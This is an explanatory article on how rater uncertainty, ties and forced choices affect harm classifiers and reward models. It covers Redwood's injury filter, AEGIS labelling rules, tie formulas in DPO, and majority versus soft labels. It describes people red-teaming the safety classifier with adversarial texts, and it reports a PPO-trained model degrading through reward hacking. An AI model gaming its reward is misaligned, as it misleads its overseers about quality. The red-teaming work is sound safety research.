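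Cross-entropy loss falls by the same amount when a classifier raises an injurious text's score from 50% to 100% as when it raises the score from 1% to 2%, but with a threshold of 2% only the second change is useful. Ziegler and colleagues tried loss functions that gave more weight to performance at the threshold, and the resulting classifiers behaved much like the ordinary ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that training has to concentrate on the threshold, because they didn't collect rigorous data on it and they varied the loss rather than the choice of texts.

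### Texts with no right answer

Some texts may have no right answer, though everyone in this argument assumed that each one does. In one text from the lab's test set, Storm tells Logan that it's good to have him back, and adds, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." Logan may have been hurt, ill or drunk. Unless the author settled the matter elsewhere in the story, there is nothing more to find out.

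Texts like this are the biggest problem for the critic's rule. If raters split evenly over a text, a classifier that already predicts 50% learns nothing from another label. If 600 of 1,000 texts near 50% are like this, the 1,000 labels carry at most 400 bits of useful information. The proportion also tends to grow, because as the classifier learns to score the texts that do have answers, their scores move away from 50% while the others stay there.

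A text that raters would split evenly over can score near the threshold only by mistake, because a calibrated classifier would give it 50% and the filter would reject it. If the classifier rates it 99.1% safe, a "Yes" or "Unsure" label would push the score in the right direction. Under forced choice, about half the labels would be "No" and would push it in the wrong direction.

Shlegeris's rule is more vulnerable to careless labels. In the lab's later test, two raters disagreed on 0.391% of the ordinary texts. If raters depart from the usual answer independently, each does so on about 0.2% of texts, or 20 in 10,000. That is tolerable at 99.1% safe, where there are 90 real errors in 10,000. But the final threshold corresponds to about 99.8% safe, where calibrated scores would mean only 18 real errors in 10,000, so about half of the injurious labels could be slips. This is probably an overestimate,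 since people make fewer slips on plainly harmless texts. Catching the slips would take little work, because only the 40 or so texts labeled injurious need a second reader.

### If a signal can find errors, why not build it in?

Shlegeris also described what he called a no-free-lunch theorem. Any signal that picks out texts the classifier is likely to get wrong could itself be part of the classifier. For example, if a second model rates some texts as dangerous that the classifier accepts, labelling those texts will probably expose errors with little effort, but the developers could also run both models and reject whatever either rates as dangerous. Similarly, if the classifier rejects 99 continuations of a story and accepts the 100th, that acceptance is suspicious. The developers could have people check such cases, or they could make the classifier stricter after each rejection.

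The argument implies that developers who run every committee member on every output can get some of the benefit of labelling contested texts without paying for the labels. Shlegeris thought this too expensive for real use, but said the core of the problem was probably solved if the only remaining step was to train one model to imitate the committee.

The argument works better for safety than for accuracy. The committee that split over the warning about bleach and ammonia can reject it as a precaution, which does little harm if the language model can write something else. But the committee needs a label to learn that the warning is harmless, because its own disagreement can't show that. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview about the project, Filan (2022) made a similar objection to the paper's version of the argument, which concerned training a model to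 find the classifier's failures. Ziegler agreed that the argument was "a little bit overstated", because human labels on those failures are new data, but still doubted that a model with the same starting knowledge could find them reliably without such data.

The lab did try a committee, asking raters to label texts on which several classifiers disagreed. Ziegler told Filan that this made better use of the labels, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper. Gleave and Irving had found no significant gain with their committees of reward models. Like theirs, the lab's classifiers started from a single pretrained model, but they trained with different settings on different subsets of the data, which may have made them more diverse. The lab's question was also clearer, since people disagree less about whether a character gets hurt than about which of two summaries is better. A label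 is therefore more likely to resolve a disagreement between injury classifiers. Without published figures, it's hard to tell which difference was more important.

Counting "Unsure" as injurious can't replace a measure of the model's own uncertainty. In one story, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reads "A few did. And they were successful." Some of the lab's classifiers accepted this, and Shlegeris suspected that they couldn't identify what "successful" referred to. Many raters would have answered "Yes", so the rule for "Unsure" labels would not have applied. Shlegeris considered training a classifier to reject whatever it didn't understand, but that would require a reliable way to detect when it didn't understand something.

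### Two misses in 2,447

By 2022 the lab had trained the classifier for three more rounds on adversarial texts, which people had designed to get injuries past it. Ziegler and colleagues then tested it on 100,033 ordinary texts, 2,447 of which described an injury, and it missed two. It wrongly rejected 24.5% of the harmless texts, but this hardly affected quality, since filtered sentences won 49.4% of comparisons with unfiltered ones. The researchers estimated that the filtered language model would describe an injury about once in 45,000 sentences, compared with once in 41 for the ordinary texts in the test. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two misses.

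The classifier from before the adversarial training had also missed two. The extra training helped only against people who were trying to beat the filter. They needed 26 minutes on average to find an injurious text that it accepted, up from 13.

The final classifier's two misses were the remark to Logan and a line about somebody's "past life", which implies that a person once died. The researchers judged that the first was "probably" injurious and the second only technically so. For a classifier this accurate, the measured failure rate depends on how raters label a handful of borderline texts, and slightly different labels would have reduced the two misses to zero.

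The raters had to label these texts without an "Unsure" option. It was missing from the ordinary test set because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels, and the lab then removed it from the adversarial test set for consistency. Two people labelled each text, and a third decided if they disagreed. That happened with 391 ordinary texts, or 0.391%, and with 351 adversarial ones, or 10.2%. (The second percentage implies about 3,440 texts, so it seems to cover more than the 1,584 in the final adversarial test set.)

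The disagreement rate for ordinary texts understates how hard the question was, because nearly 98% of those texts contain no injury. There was about one disagreement for every six injurious texts. In the adversarial set, according to Ziegler and colleagues, raters answered "Yes" to many relatively borderline texts because they had no "Undecided" option. Some of the classifier's recorded failures in that set were therefore texts that a rater might have preferred to leave undecided.

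### The lab's second thoughts

Redwood Research later added a note to its May 2022 summary of the project, calling the tone "overly positive" given the "somewhat weak results". Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), explained why that September in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The lab had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury, but it "fell well short of that target". Random samples still contained failures. A colleague also needed only about 40 minutes to find a text in which a character unmistakably dies but the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of injury.

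The classifier learned surprisingly little from the adversarial texts. With a threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of the held-out adversarial texts, even though 79% of those in the training set counted as injurious. (The paper gives 62% for the training set, perhaps because it leaves out the "Unsure" answers.) Any caution in filtering such texts therefore came from the strict threshold. dmz attributes the poor fit to the models' small size.

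Most of the adversarial texts were also borderline, with injuries that a reader had to infer, and dmz finds it unsurprising that training on them didn't prevent blatant failures. Any method that collects mostly borderline examples runs this risk, because such examples may do little to prevent blatant errors elsewhere, which matter more in a safety filter.

Ziegler told Filan that counting ambiguous texts as injurious made sense for training but not for testing, where it made the task harder by focusing it on borderline cases. Ziegler thought it would have been better to define real failures narrowly and use a broader definition for training, as a safety margin. Developers who keep "Unsure" as a separate label can do this easily by treating both "Yes" and "Unsure" as injurious in training and counting only a missed "Yes" as a failure in testing. The lab couldn't rescore its test this way because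 the raters had never been able to answer "Unsure".

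## Turning an undecided answer into a training signal

Ziegler and colleagues counted every "Unsure" as an injury because they were building a cautious filter. Developers who want an accurate estimate of what people think, or a model that seldom refuses harmless requests, need a different rule. They can drop undecided answers, label them halfway between the two sides, count them all as harmless, or train the model to predict "undecided" as a third label. For comparisons, they can also use a formula that gives ties a separate probability.

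### One set of labels, four harm probabilities

Suppose a harm classifier can't distinguish between 100 similar texts. Raters call 10 of them harmful and 50 harmless, and are undecided about the other 40. Training moves the predicted probability of harm towards the average target, so the prediction depends on the target that developers assign to those 40.

| Rule for the 40 | Target | Learned probability of harm | Assumption |
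|---|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful | 1 | 50/100 = 0.50 | Letting a doubtful text through is as bad as letting a harmful one through |
| Soft label | 0.5 | (10 + 20)/100 = 0.30 | A doubtful text is as likely to be harmful as harmless |
| Drop | None | 10/60 = 0.17 | The 40 would have split in the same way as the other 60 |
| Count as harmless | 0 | 10/100 = 0.10 | Doubt is no reason to block a text |
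| Third class | "Undecided" | 0.10, with 0.40 for "undecided" | The classifier can learn to predict doubt from the text |

With an acceptance threshold of 0.2, the filter blocks these texts under the first two rules and lets them through under the next two.

Counting undecided answers as harmful suits a filter when blocking text does little harm, as in the injury project. If undecided answers count as harmless instead, the score is the probability that a rater would call the text harmful rather than undecided or harmless, which is a better basis for suspending someone's account.

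The loss for a soft label of 0.5 is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is the average of the losses for "harmful" and "harmless". On average, the classifier therefore learns the same probability as it would from raters who toss a coin when they are unsure, but without the luck of the toss. With 40 coin tosses among 100 labels, luck typically shifts the result by about 0.03. With 4 among 10, it shifts it by 0.10.

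However, a soft label still pulls the classifier's score toward its target. If the classifier gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 0.05 and the rater doesn't understand the question, a target of 0.5 pushes the score up. Soft labels are suitable when the rater understands the text and finds it borderline.

Dropping the 40 answers has the same effect as assuming that about 7 of those texts are harmful and 33 harmless. That assumption is reasonable if the raters were undecided for a reason unrelated to harm, such as not being able to read the language, but poor if they were undecided because the texts were borderline. If raters are undecided about every text of some kind, dropping their answers leaves the classifier with no labels for that kind.

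A third class postpones the decision. The classifier learns separate probabilities for "harmful", "harmless" and "undecided", and developers can later compute

P(harmful) + w × P(undecided)

where w is 1, 0.5 or 0 for the first, second and fourth rules. Dividing 0.10 by 0.60 gives the third. A children's app and a crime-fiction site could use the same classifier with different values of w. But a reward model has to output one number, so its developers must choose w before they train another model on the reward. The "undecided" class can also be too rare to learn well, or combine several reasons for doubt.

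The choice of rule matters more when kinds of text differ in their share of undecided answers, because the rules can then rank the texts in different orders, which developers can't correct with a single threshold. Suppose raters call 25 texts of a second kind harmful and 75 harmless, with none undecided. These texts score 0.25 under every rule. That is lower than the first kind's score if developers count undecided answers as harmful or give them a soft label, but higher if they drop them or count them as harmless. If every kind of text had the same share of undecided answers, all four rules would produce the same order, and developers could correct a bad choice by moving the threshold.

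### The same labels, trained both ways

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA tried two of these rules on the same data in *AEGIS*. They had 12 people label conversations with a language model. The labels included "Safe", a list of risks and "Needs Caution", which let raters avoid calling an ambiguous text unsafe. The dataset has 3,461 "Needs Caution" labels and 10,085 "Safe" ones. The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's harm classifier. They counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe when training the "defensive" version and as safe when training the "permissive" one.

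| Test set | Ranking quality, defensive | Ranking quality, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Both versions had almost the same area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking quality and depends only on the order of the scores. Their F1 scores, which also depend on the classifier's threshold, differed a lot. In this case, then, the rule for undecided answers worked much like a change of threshold.

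That may not hold for a classifier trained from scratch. Before either round of fine-tuning, Llama Guard already ranked the AEGIS test examples well, with a score of 0.930, so the new labels had little room to change the order. The defensive version also had an advantage on the AEGIS test. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), the evaluation always counted ambiguous examples as unsafe, and 148 of the 1,199 test examples were ambiguous.

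NVIDIA has since used both rules. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video generator that screens prompts with the defensive version and shows an error message if the classifier blocks a prompt. But in *AEGIS2.0* (2025), which uses a larger dataset, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as safe in every experiment and left the defensive version to future work. They argue that the rule should depend on the product, since people using a chatbot for gaming would tolerate more dark humour than business users.

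The rule matters more when several raters vote on each text. Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three annotations per example and trained on the majority label. Suppose three independent raters each answer "harmful" 10% of the time, "not harmful" 50% and "undecided" 40%, and developers convert each undecided answer before counting the votes. The majority is then "harmful" for 50% of texts under the defensive rule and about 3% under the permissive one. With one rater, the figures are 50% and 10%.

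Developers also need a rule for when raters split evenly, and it may differ from their rule for one rater's doubt. Ghosh and colleagues resolved such doubt as "safe", but *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), which uses the AEGIS2.0 data, labels a prompt unsafe if equal numbers of raters called it safe and unsafe.

### Two formulas for ties

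For comparisons, the simplest rule is again a soft label. Christiano and colleagues gave each video clip a target of 0.5 if people called the two equally good, and they left the pair out of the database if people couldn't compare them. They noted that ties are informative as long as they aren't too common. (If every pair were a tie, a reward model could fit the data perfectly by giving every clip the same reward.)

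A soft label works with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but that model has no separate probability for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two older formulas that include one. Both start from the hidden strengths of the two outputs, λA and λB, and add a tie parameter ν.

The first, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, is the model that Bıyık and colleagues used for their simulated users, with ν = exp(δ), where δ is the smallest difference that a person can perceive:

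P(A wins) = λA / (λA + νλB)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λAλB / [(λA + νλB)(λB + νλA)]

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

P(A wins) = λA / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λAλB) / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

In both models, swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins. The tie parameter ν sets how often people call two equally good outputs a tie. That share is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) for Rao-Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) for Davidson. Ties disappear at ν = 1 in Rao-Kupper and ν = 0 in Davidson, which reduces both models to Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good outputs tie half the time, so ν is 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson. The table shows the models' predictions with these values.

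| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

The effect of dropping ties depends on the model. In Davidson's model, the odds of A winning rather than B are always λA to λB, as in Bradley-Terry, so developers who drop the ties and fit Bradley-Terry still get the right reward gap, though from fewer labels. In the Rao-Kupper model, the odds at a reward gap of 3 are 53 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, so the same procedure would produce a gap of about 4.

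A tie label pulls the two rewards together under either formula. Write d for the reward gap rA − rB, α for log ν and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss for a tie is −log P(tie), and in the Rao-Kupper model its derivative with respect to d is

σ(α + d) − σ(α − d)

The derivative is positive if A has the higher reward, negative if B does, and zero if the rewards are equal. Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers the higher reward and raises the lower one until they are equal. At a gap of 3, the derivative is 0.85 for Rao-Kupper, 0.32 for Davidson and 0.45 for a soft label with Bradley-Terry.

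The soft label is closely related to Davidson's model. Apart from a constant, Davidson's loss for a tie is half the loss for "A wins" plus half the loss for "B wins", which is the soft-label loss computed with different probabilities. The main benefit of either formula is that it predicts how often people will call a pair a tie, which developers can check against the labels.

Training a reward model on ties with the Rao-Kupper formula also requires choosing a tie parameter. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), who used the formula as the loss in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, tried values of 2, 5 and 10 and settled on 5, at which equally good outputs tie two thirds of the time. They also proved that forcing people to choose between tied outputs shrinks the learned reward gaps.

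Because they had no human labels with ties, Liu and colleagues used language models to identify equally good pairs in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. People seem to see ties much more often. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people compared 720 pairs from Anthropic's data and could answer "None" instead of choosing a response. About 20% of their answers expressed no clear preference. The two studies used different questions, but a tie parameter fitted to the language models' answers would probably be much too low for human raters.

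### Ties without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without first training a reward model. It defines the reward of an output y by how much training has changed the output's probability:

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability of output y under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The full formula has another term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons. If training has doubled the probability of A and left B's unchanged, A's reward is β log 2 higher than B's.

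Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the tie models. A tie then trains the language model to change the probabilities of both outputs by the same factor. If the original model was three times as likely to write A as B, training on the tie encourages the new model to keep that ratio and so stay close to the original.

They tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Ordinary DPO did worse when they added the ties to its training data, because it had to treat the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner. The two tie models did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the original model.

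This is good evidence that the tie losses work as intended, but weaker evidence about undecided raters, because no person had labelled any of these pairs a tie. For summarisation, the researchers chose the ties with a model they had already trained with DPO.

### What developers have done with real answers

Many developers avoid ties. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. The Qwen2 team used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, which leaves few close pairs to label. How much data developers lose by dropping ties depends on how often raters choose them. With raters like those in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, developers would lose a fifth of the answers they had paid for.

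*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, describes a forced choice with a second question. Raters had to pick a response and then say how much better it was, on a four-point scale that ended in "negligibly better / unsure". The loss for the reward models was

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where m is a margin that depends on the second answer. In the version with large margins, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". An unsure rater's pick therefore still counted as a win. If both responses have the same reward, a "significantly better" label pushes them apart with a strength of 0.95 and an "unsure" label with a strength of 0.5. A soft label wouldn't push them apart at all.

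Most of these picks probably contained little information. Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models each matched the rater's choice on only about 55% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs in their own domain, compared with 94% and 81% of the "significantly better" pairs. The share of unsure pairs also rose sharply as Meta's chat models improved, because raters more often had to choose between two good responses. The rule for handling undecided answers can therefore affect much more of the data late in a project than at the start.

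NVIDIA's rule for more than 40,000 comparisons appears in Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but raters could answer that neither response was valid. The researchers then processed the ratings as follows:

1. Remove the pair if anyone answered that neither response was valid.
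2. Keep the three ratings that agree most, and remove the pair if these differ by more than 2 points.
3. Average the three ratings and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Publish pairs that end up at 0, but leave them out of reward model training.

Under these rules, a pair can reach 0 only if two raters find one response slightly better and the third finds the other slightly better, which gives an average of a third of a point. The "ties" that NVIDIA drops are therefore two-to-one votes by raters who had no option to call the responses equal. As a soft label, such a vote would have a target of 0.67, or a reward gap of about 0.7.

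Dropping these pairs also affects some parts of the dataset more than others. Ratings for the multilingual conversations cluster around 0, while those for general, science and coding conversations cluster around −2 and 2. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a different company supplied the multilingual raters, or because the prompts were easier. If the company is the reason, the number of dropped pairs partly reflects how it trained its raters.

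*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) derives ties from pass/fail verdicts on single videos. Raters might judge, for example, whether a person's body looks deformed. The researchers treat every pass as better than every fail and give pairs of passes a target of 0.5. They argue that without such ties, a reward model could give some good videos much higher rewards than others because of an irrelevant feature, and a video generator would learn to produce that feature.

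They never pair two fails as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. Similarly, if the reward measures only harm, two harmless outputs are tied, but two harmful ones may not be, since a bomb recipe is worse than an insult. In the safety comparisons for *Llama 2*, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%, so this rule would make nearly half the pairs ties and leave out about a third. The rule would be a mistake for a reward that also measures helpfulness, since one harmless answer can be far more useful than another.

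### Why "equal" and "cannot judge" need different losses

Unlike "cannot judge", the label "equal" is evidence of a small reward gap. The table shows what happens if developers treat the two labels alike. In the first example, answer A correctly warns that two heart medicines are dangerous together, and B says they are safe. In the second, A and B are refusals in almost the same words. Few raters choose between them, and most who do pick A because it comes first.

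| Answers from 100 raters | Reward gap if developers drop the 80 | Reward gap with soft labels for the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart medicines: 19 choose A, 1 chooses B, 80 can't judge | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Refusals: 15 choose A, 5 choose B, 80 say "equal" | 1.1 | 0.2 |

For the heart medicines, soft labels almost erase what the informed raters know. For the refusals, dropping the ties teaches the reward model a preference that hardly anyone has. Each rule works for only one of these examples, so developers need two buttons or a follow-up question to separate ties from uncertainty. Meta's "negligibly better / unsure" combined the two. NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" has a similar problem, because raters for AEGIS2.0 had instructions to use it both when they weren't sure a text was toxic and when they lacked context.

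A recent theory of choice also separates abstention from equality. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, generalise the model behind DPO so that people can decline to choose. If uA and uB are the values of the two outputs, then

P(A chosen) = F(uA − uB)

where F increases with the gap and F(d) + F(−d) is at most 1. Whatever is left over is the probability of abstention. In Bradley-Terry the sum is always exactly 1, so nobody can abstain.

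Zhou and colleagues interpret an abstention as a sign that two options are hard to compare, rather than as a rejection of both. In one of their examples, people prefer one candidate for a keynote speech to another, but some won't choose because the two have such different profiles. The theory assumes that a chain of intermediate candidates connects the two, each easy to compare with the next.

It also assumes that nobody abstains when choosing between two copies of the same option, so F(0) is one half. Two outputs of equal value therefore split the choices evenly with no abstentions, whereas in the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models such outputs produce the most ties. The training loss ignores abstentions, as Christiano and colleagues did, and uses only the pairs in which somebody made a choice.

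However, abstention in this theory still depends only on the difference in value. The theory predicts that people will abstain equally often on a pair of answers about heart medicines and a pair of jokes if the difference is the same, although far more people can judge a joke. Developers who want to account for missing knowledge need a second model that predicts who can answer, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues trained on skipped questions.

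## Whether forced choices distort what reward models learn

If a labelling task offers only A and B, developers have no undecided answers to convert, drop or model. Raters who are unsure still have to pick one, and nothing in the data marks those labels as uncertain. How much harm this does depends largely on how people choose when they are unsure.

The case for forced choice rests on the idea that unsure raters still lean one way. Someone who finds two answers about insomnia almost equally good may still slightly prefer answer A. If 100 such raters follow their leanings, perhaps 55 pick A. Bradley-Terry turns that split into a reward gap of only 0.2, so the raters' doubt is reflected in the small gap. With an "about equal" button, many of them would not have recorded their faint but real preference.

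### One reward gap, five sets of labels

The Rao-Kupper formula, which gives ties their own probability, shows what this argument requires. Suppose A's reward is 1 point higher than B's and the tie parameter ν is 2, so that equally good outputs would tie a third of the time. If raters can answer "about equal", 57.6% pick A, 15.5% pick B and 26.9% call the outputs equal. The table shows the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from a large number of answers under different ways of handling the undecided 26.9%.

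| The undecided raters' answers | Share for A | Share for B | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow a faint leaning (58% pick A) | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.00 |
| They toss a coin | 71.0% | 29.0% | 0.90 |
| They answer "about equal" and developers drop it | 78.8% | 21.2% | 1.31 |
| They all pick A | 84.5% | 15.5% | 1.69 |
| They all pick B | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0.31 |

If raters who are forced to choose follow their leanings, the reward model learns the correct gap between two responses. One way to derive the Rao-Kupper model is to assume that each rater perceives the true gap plus a random error, and answers "about equal" if the perceived gap is smaller than log ν. A rater who must choose and goes by the sign of the perceived gap, however small, then answers as Bradley-Terry predicts.

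Dropping undecided answers widens the fitted reward gap, and the error here is three times as large as the shrinkage caused by settling them with a coin toss. A soft label of 0.5 gives the same fitted gap as the coin toss. So developers who would otherwise drop ties or give them soft labels lose little by forcing a choice, provided that annotators guess fairly and the developers collect many answers.

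Liu and colleagues assume that undecided raters toss a coin, and prove that the fitted gap is then

d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))]

where d is the true gap. The second term always pulls the result towards zero. Its size stays below log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.22 if ν is 2 and 0.96 if ν is 5. They argue that this matters because most gaps are small to begin with. In an earlier study that they cite, ten reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons gave 83.6% of the pairs an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94. One pair consisted of two replies to a request for help with a running routine. Both replies asked the user what kind of running or program they had in mind, and the average gap was 0.003.

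Liu and colleagues undo the shrinkage during training. This is possible because the fitted gap always rises with the true gap, so each fitted value corresponds to one true value. But the correction needs a value for ν, which can't be estimated from forced answers because they contain no ties. They also report that the tie formula clearly beat Bradley-Terry on data with ties, although language models had labeled those ties.

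Uniform shrinkage would be easy to handle because it doesn't change which output has the higher reward. Developers also usually penalise a language model for moving away from its original version, and shrinking every reward by 10% has the same effect as making that penalty 11% stronger. Uneven shrinkage is harder to fix. If raters are undecided far more often about medical answers, so that ν is 5 for those and 2 for everything else, coin tosses reduce a true gap of 1 to 0.58 for medical answers and to 0.90 elsewhere, and the reward model undervalues good medical answers relative to other good outputs.

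Forced choices do more damage when unsure raters share a habit that depends on content, such as choosing the refusal when in doubt, than when they choose at random. A habit of always picking the output on the left does no extra damage if the labelling tool shuffles the positions, but shuffling can't correct a preference for refusals. Every refusal then gains log ν, or 0.69, against other answers, and a Bradley-Terry model can fit this perfectly by adding 0.69 to the reward of refusals. A helpful answer that is really better than a refusal by 0.5 ends up worse by 0.19. Collecting more labels reduces the random error in the rewards but leaves the order wrong.

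### Do unsure people lean or guess?

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, faced this question long before machine learning researchers did. In a typical experiment, an observer sees two patterns and says which has more contrast. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, recorded whether people found two weights equal and counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019, *The Do’s and Don’ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*). In reward model training, this amounts to a soft label of 0.5.

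The third answer fell out of use after signal detection theory arrived, which assumes that one of the two stimuli always seems at least slightly stronger. But researchers kept telling observers to guess when they were unsure. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) propose that people really are undecided when the perceived difference is too small, and that they then guess when forced to choose, often with a bias towards one side.

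They used simulations to test how much forcing a choice reduces accuracy. For each kind of task, they created 2,000 artificial observers with known abilities, took 880 answers from each, and estimated the abilities from those answers. Three-way answers gave more accurate estimates than the same number of forced ones. Estimates of how often an observer had been undecided were especially poor with forced answers, because an observer who is never undecided but needs extra evidence to say "second" gives nearly the same answers as one who is often undecided and usually guesses "first".

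The artificial observers guessed because the model made them guess, so the simulation can't show that people do. The paper's reanalysis of real answers is more informative. Two people compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines, once with three possible answers and once with two. Orientation is known to affect how long a line looks, and a model without this effect fitted the three-way answers very badly. But it fitted the same people's forced answers almost as well as the correct model did, because biased guessing could account for the discrepancy. A developer with forced labels could similarly be unable to tell whether raters prefer refusals or only choose them when undecided.

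Even unbiased guesses distort a measured threshold, which is often defined as the difference at which 75% of answers favour the stronger stimulus. Raters who follow their leanings reach 75% at a reward gap of 1.10. Raters who toss a coin when undecided reach it at 1.22 if ν is 2 and at about 1.75 if ν is 5. Collecting more answers would make these estimates more precise but would not bring them closer to 1.10.

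The value of an "about equal" button therefore depends on what raters would do without it. Suppose that two outputs are equally good and that developers know ν. A three-way answer then carries 1.5 times as much Fisher information as a forced answer from a rater who would toss a coin if ν is 2, and 3 times as much if ν is 5. Compared with a forced answer from a rater who follows a real leaning, it carries 1.19 times as much if ν is 2 but only 0.93 times as much if ν is 5, so the button can lose information if raters press it too readily.

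One experiment suggests that guesses may reflect some leaning toward one answer. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes a task in which observers saw three blurred spots and judged whether the middle one lay above or below the line through the other two. When unsure, they guessed in one condition and answered "up" in another. Answering "up" when unsure shifted the curve that relates the spot's true position to the share of "up" answers, but did not significantly change its slope. Purely random guesses should have made the curve flatter in the guessing condition, by about 11% at its midpoint if ν were 2. The lack of a significant difference is weak support for leaning, since an effect of that size would be hard to detect.

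The shift itself matters for harm verdicts, where raters judge one text at a time. A rater who labels many texts "harmful" may find them worse than other people do, or may be following the rule "when in doubt, harmful". García Pérez and Alcalá Quintana show in *Shifts of the psychometric function* that forced answers about single items can't distinguish such a rule from a real difference in perception. An "undecided" option helps only under assumptions that judgments of single items can't test, but three-way comparisons can separate the rule from the difference in perception. So developers who add an "unsure" button to harm verdicts can see when a rater hesitated, but they may still not learn where that rater really draws the line between harmful and harmless.

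NVIDIA's two ways of counting "Needs Caution" labels had a similar effect. They changed the classifier's decisions but barely changed how it ranked the texts.

### When the frequencies disappear

Raters following their leanings perfectly helps only if the training data preserves how often they chose each response. A single label per pair can't show that frequency, so the reward model has to infer it from similar pairs. A pair that is hard for an unusual reason may have no similar ones in the data.

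By design, a majority vote discards how often raters chose each response. If undecided raters toss a coin in the example above, each rater picks A with a probability of 71%. A majority of three picks A 80% of the time, and a majority of five 85% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these verdicts learns a reward gap of 1.37 with three raters or 1.74 with five, instead of the 0.90 it would learn from individual choices. Adding raters therefore widens the learned gap even though their preferences haven't changed.

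In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), Fang, Han and colleagues compared majority labels with soft labels, which record the share of raters who preferred each response. They trained small Llama models on datasets with several votes per pair and tested them on the RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model and two of the datasets. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

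| Training data and benchmark | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier score, soft | Brier score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better than majority labels in every case except MultiPref on RewardBench. On PPE-P the accuracy differences were small, but the majority-label models had Brier scores above 0.25. They picked the right response more often than chance, yet their probabilities were so overconfident that always predicting 50% would have scored better.

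The overconfidence did more damage in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. With majority labels, the answers quickly got worse through reward hacking, in which a language model finds outputs that earn high rewards without being good. When the researchers used the reward models only to choose the best of several finished answers, majority and soft labels performed about equally well. Both kinds of label come from votes for one response or the other, so the experiment compares two ways of storing forced choices and doesn't test a third option such as "undecided".

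A reward model may fail to recognise a disputed pair even when every vote is kept. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, the researchers found disagreement about the winner in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

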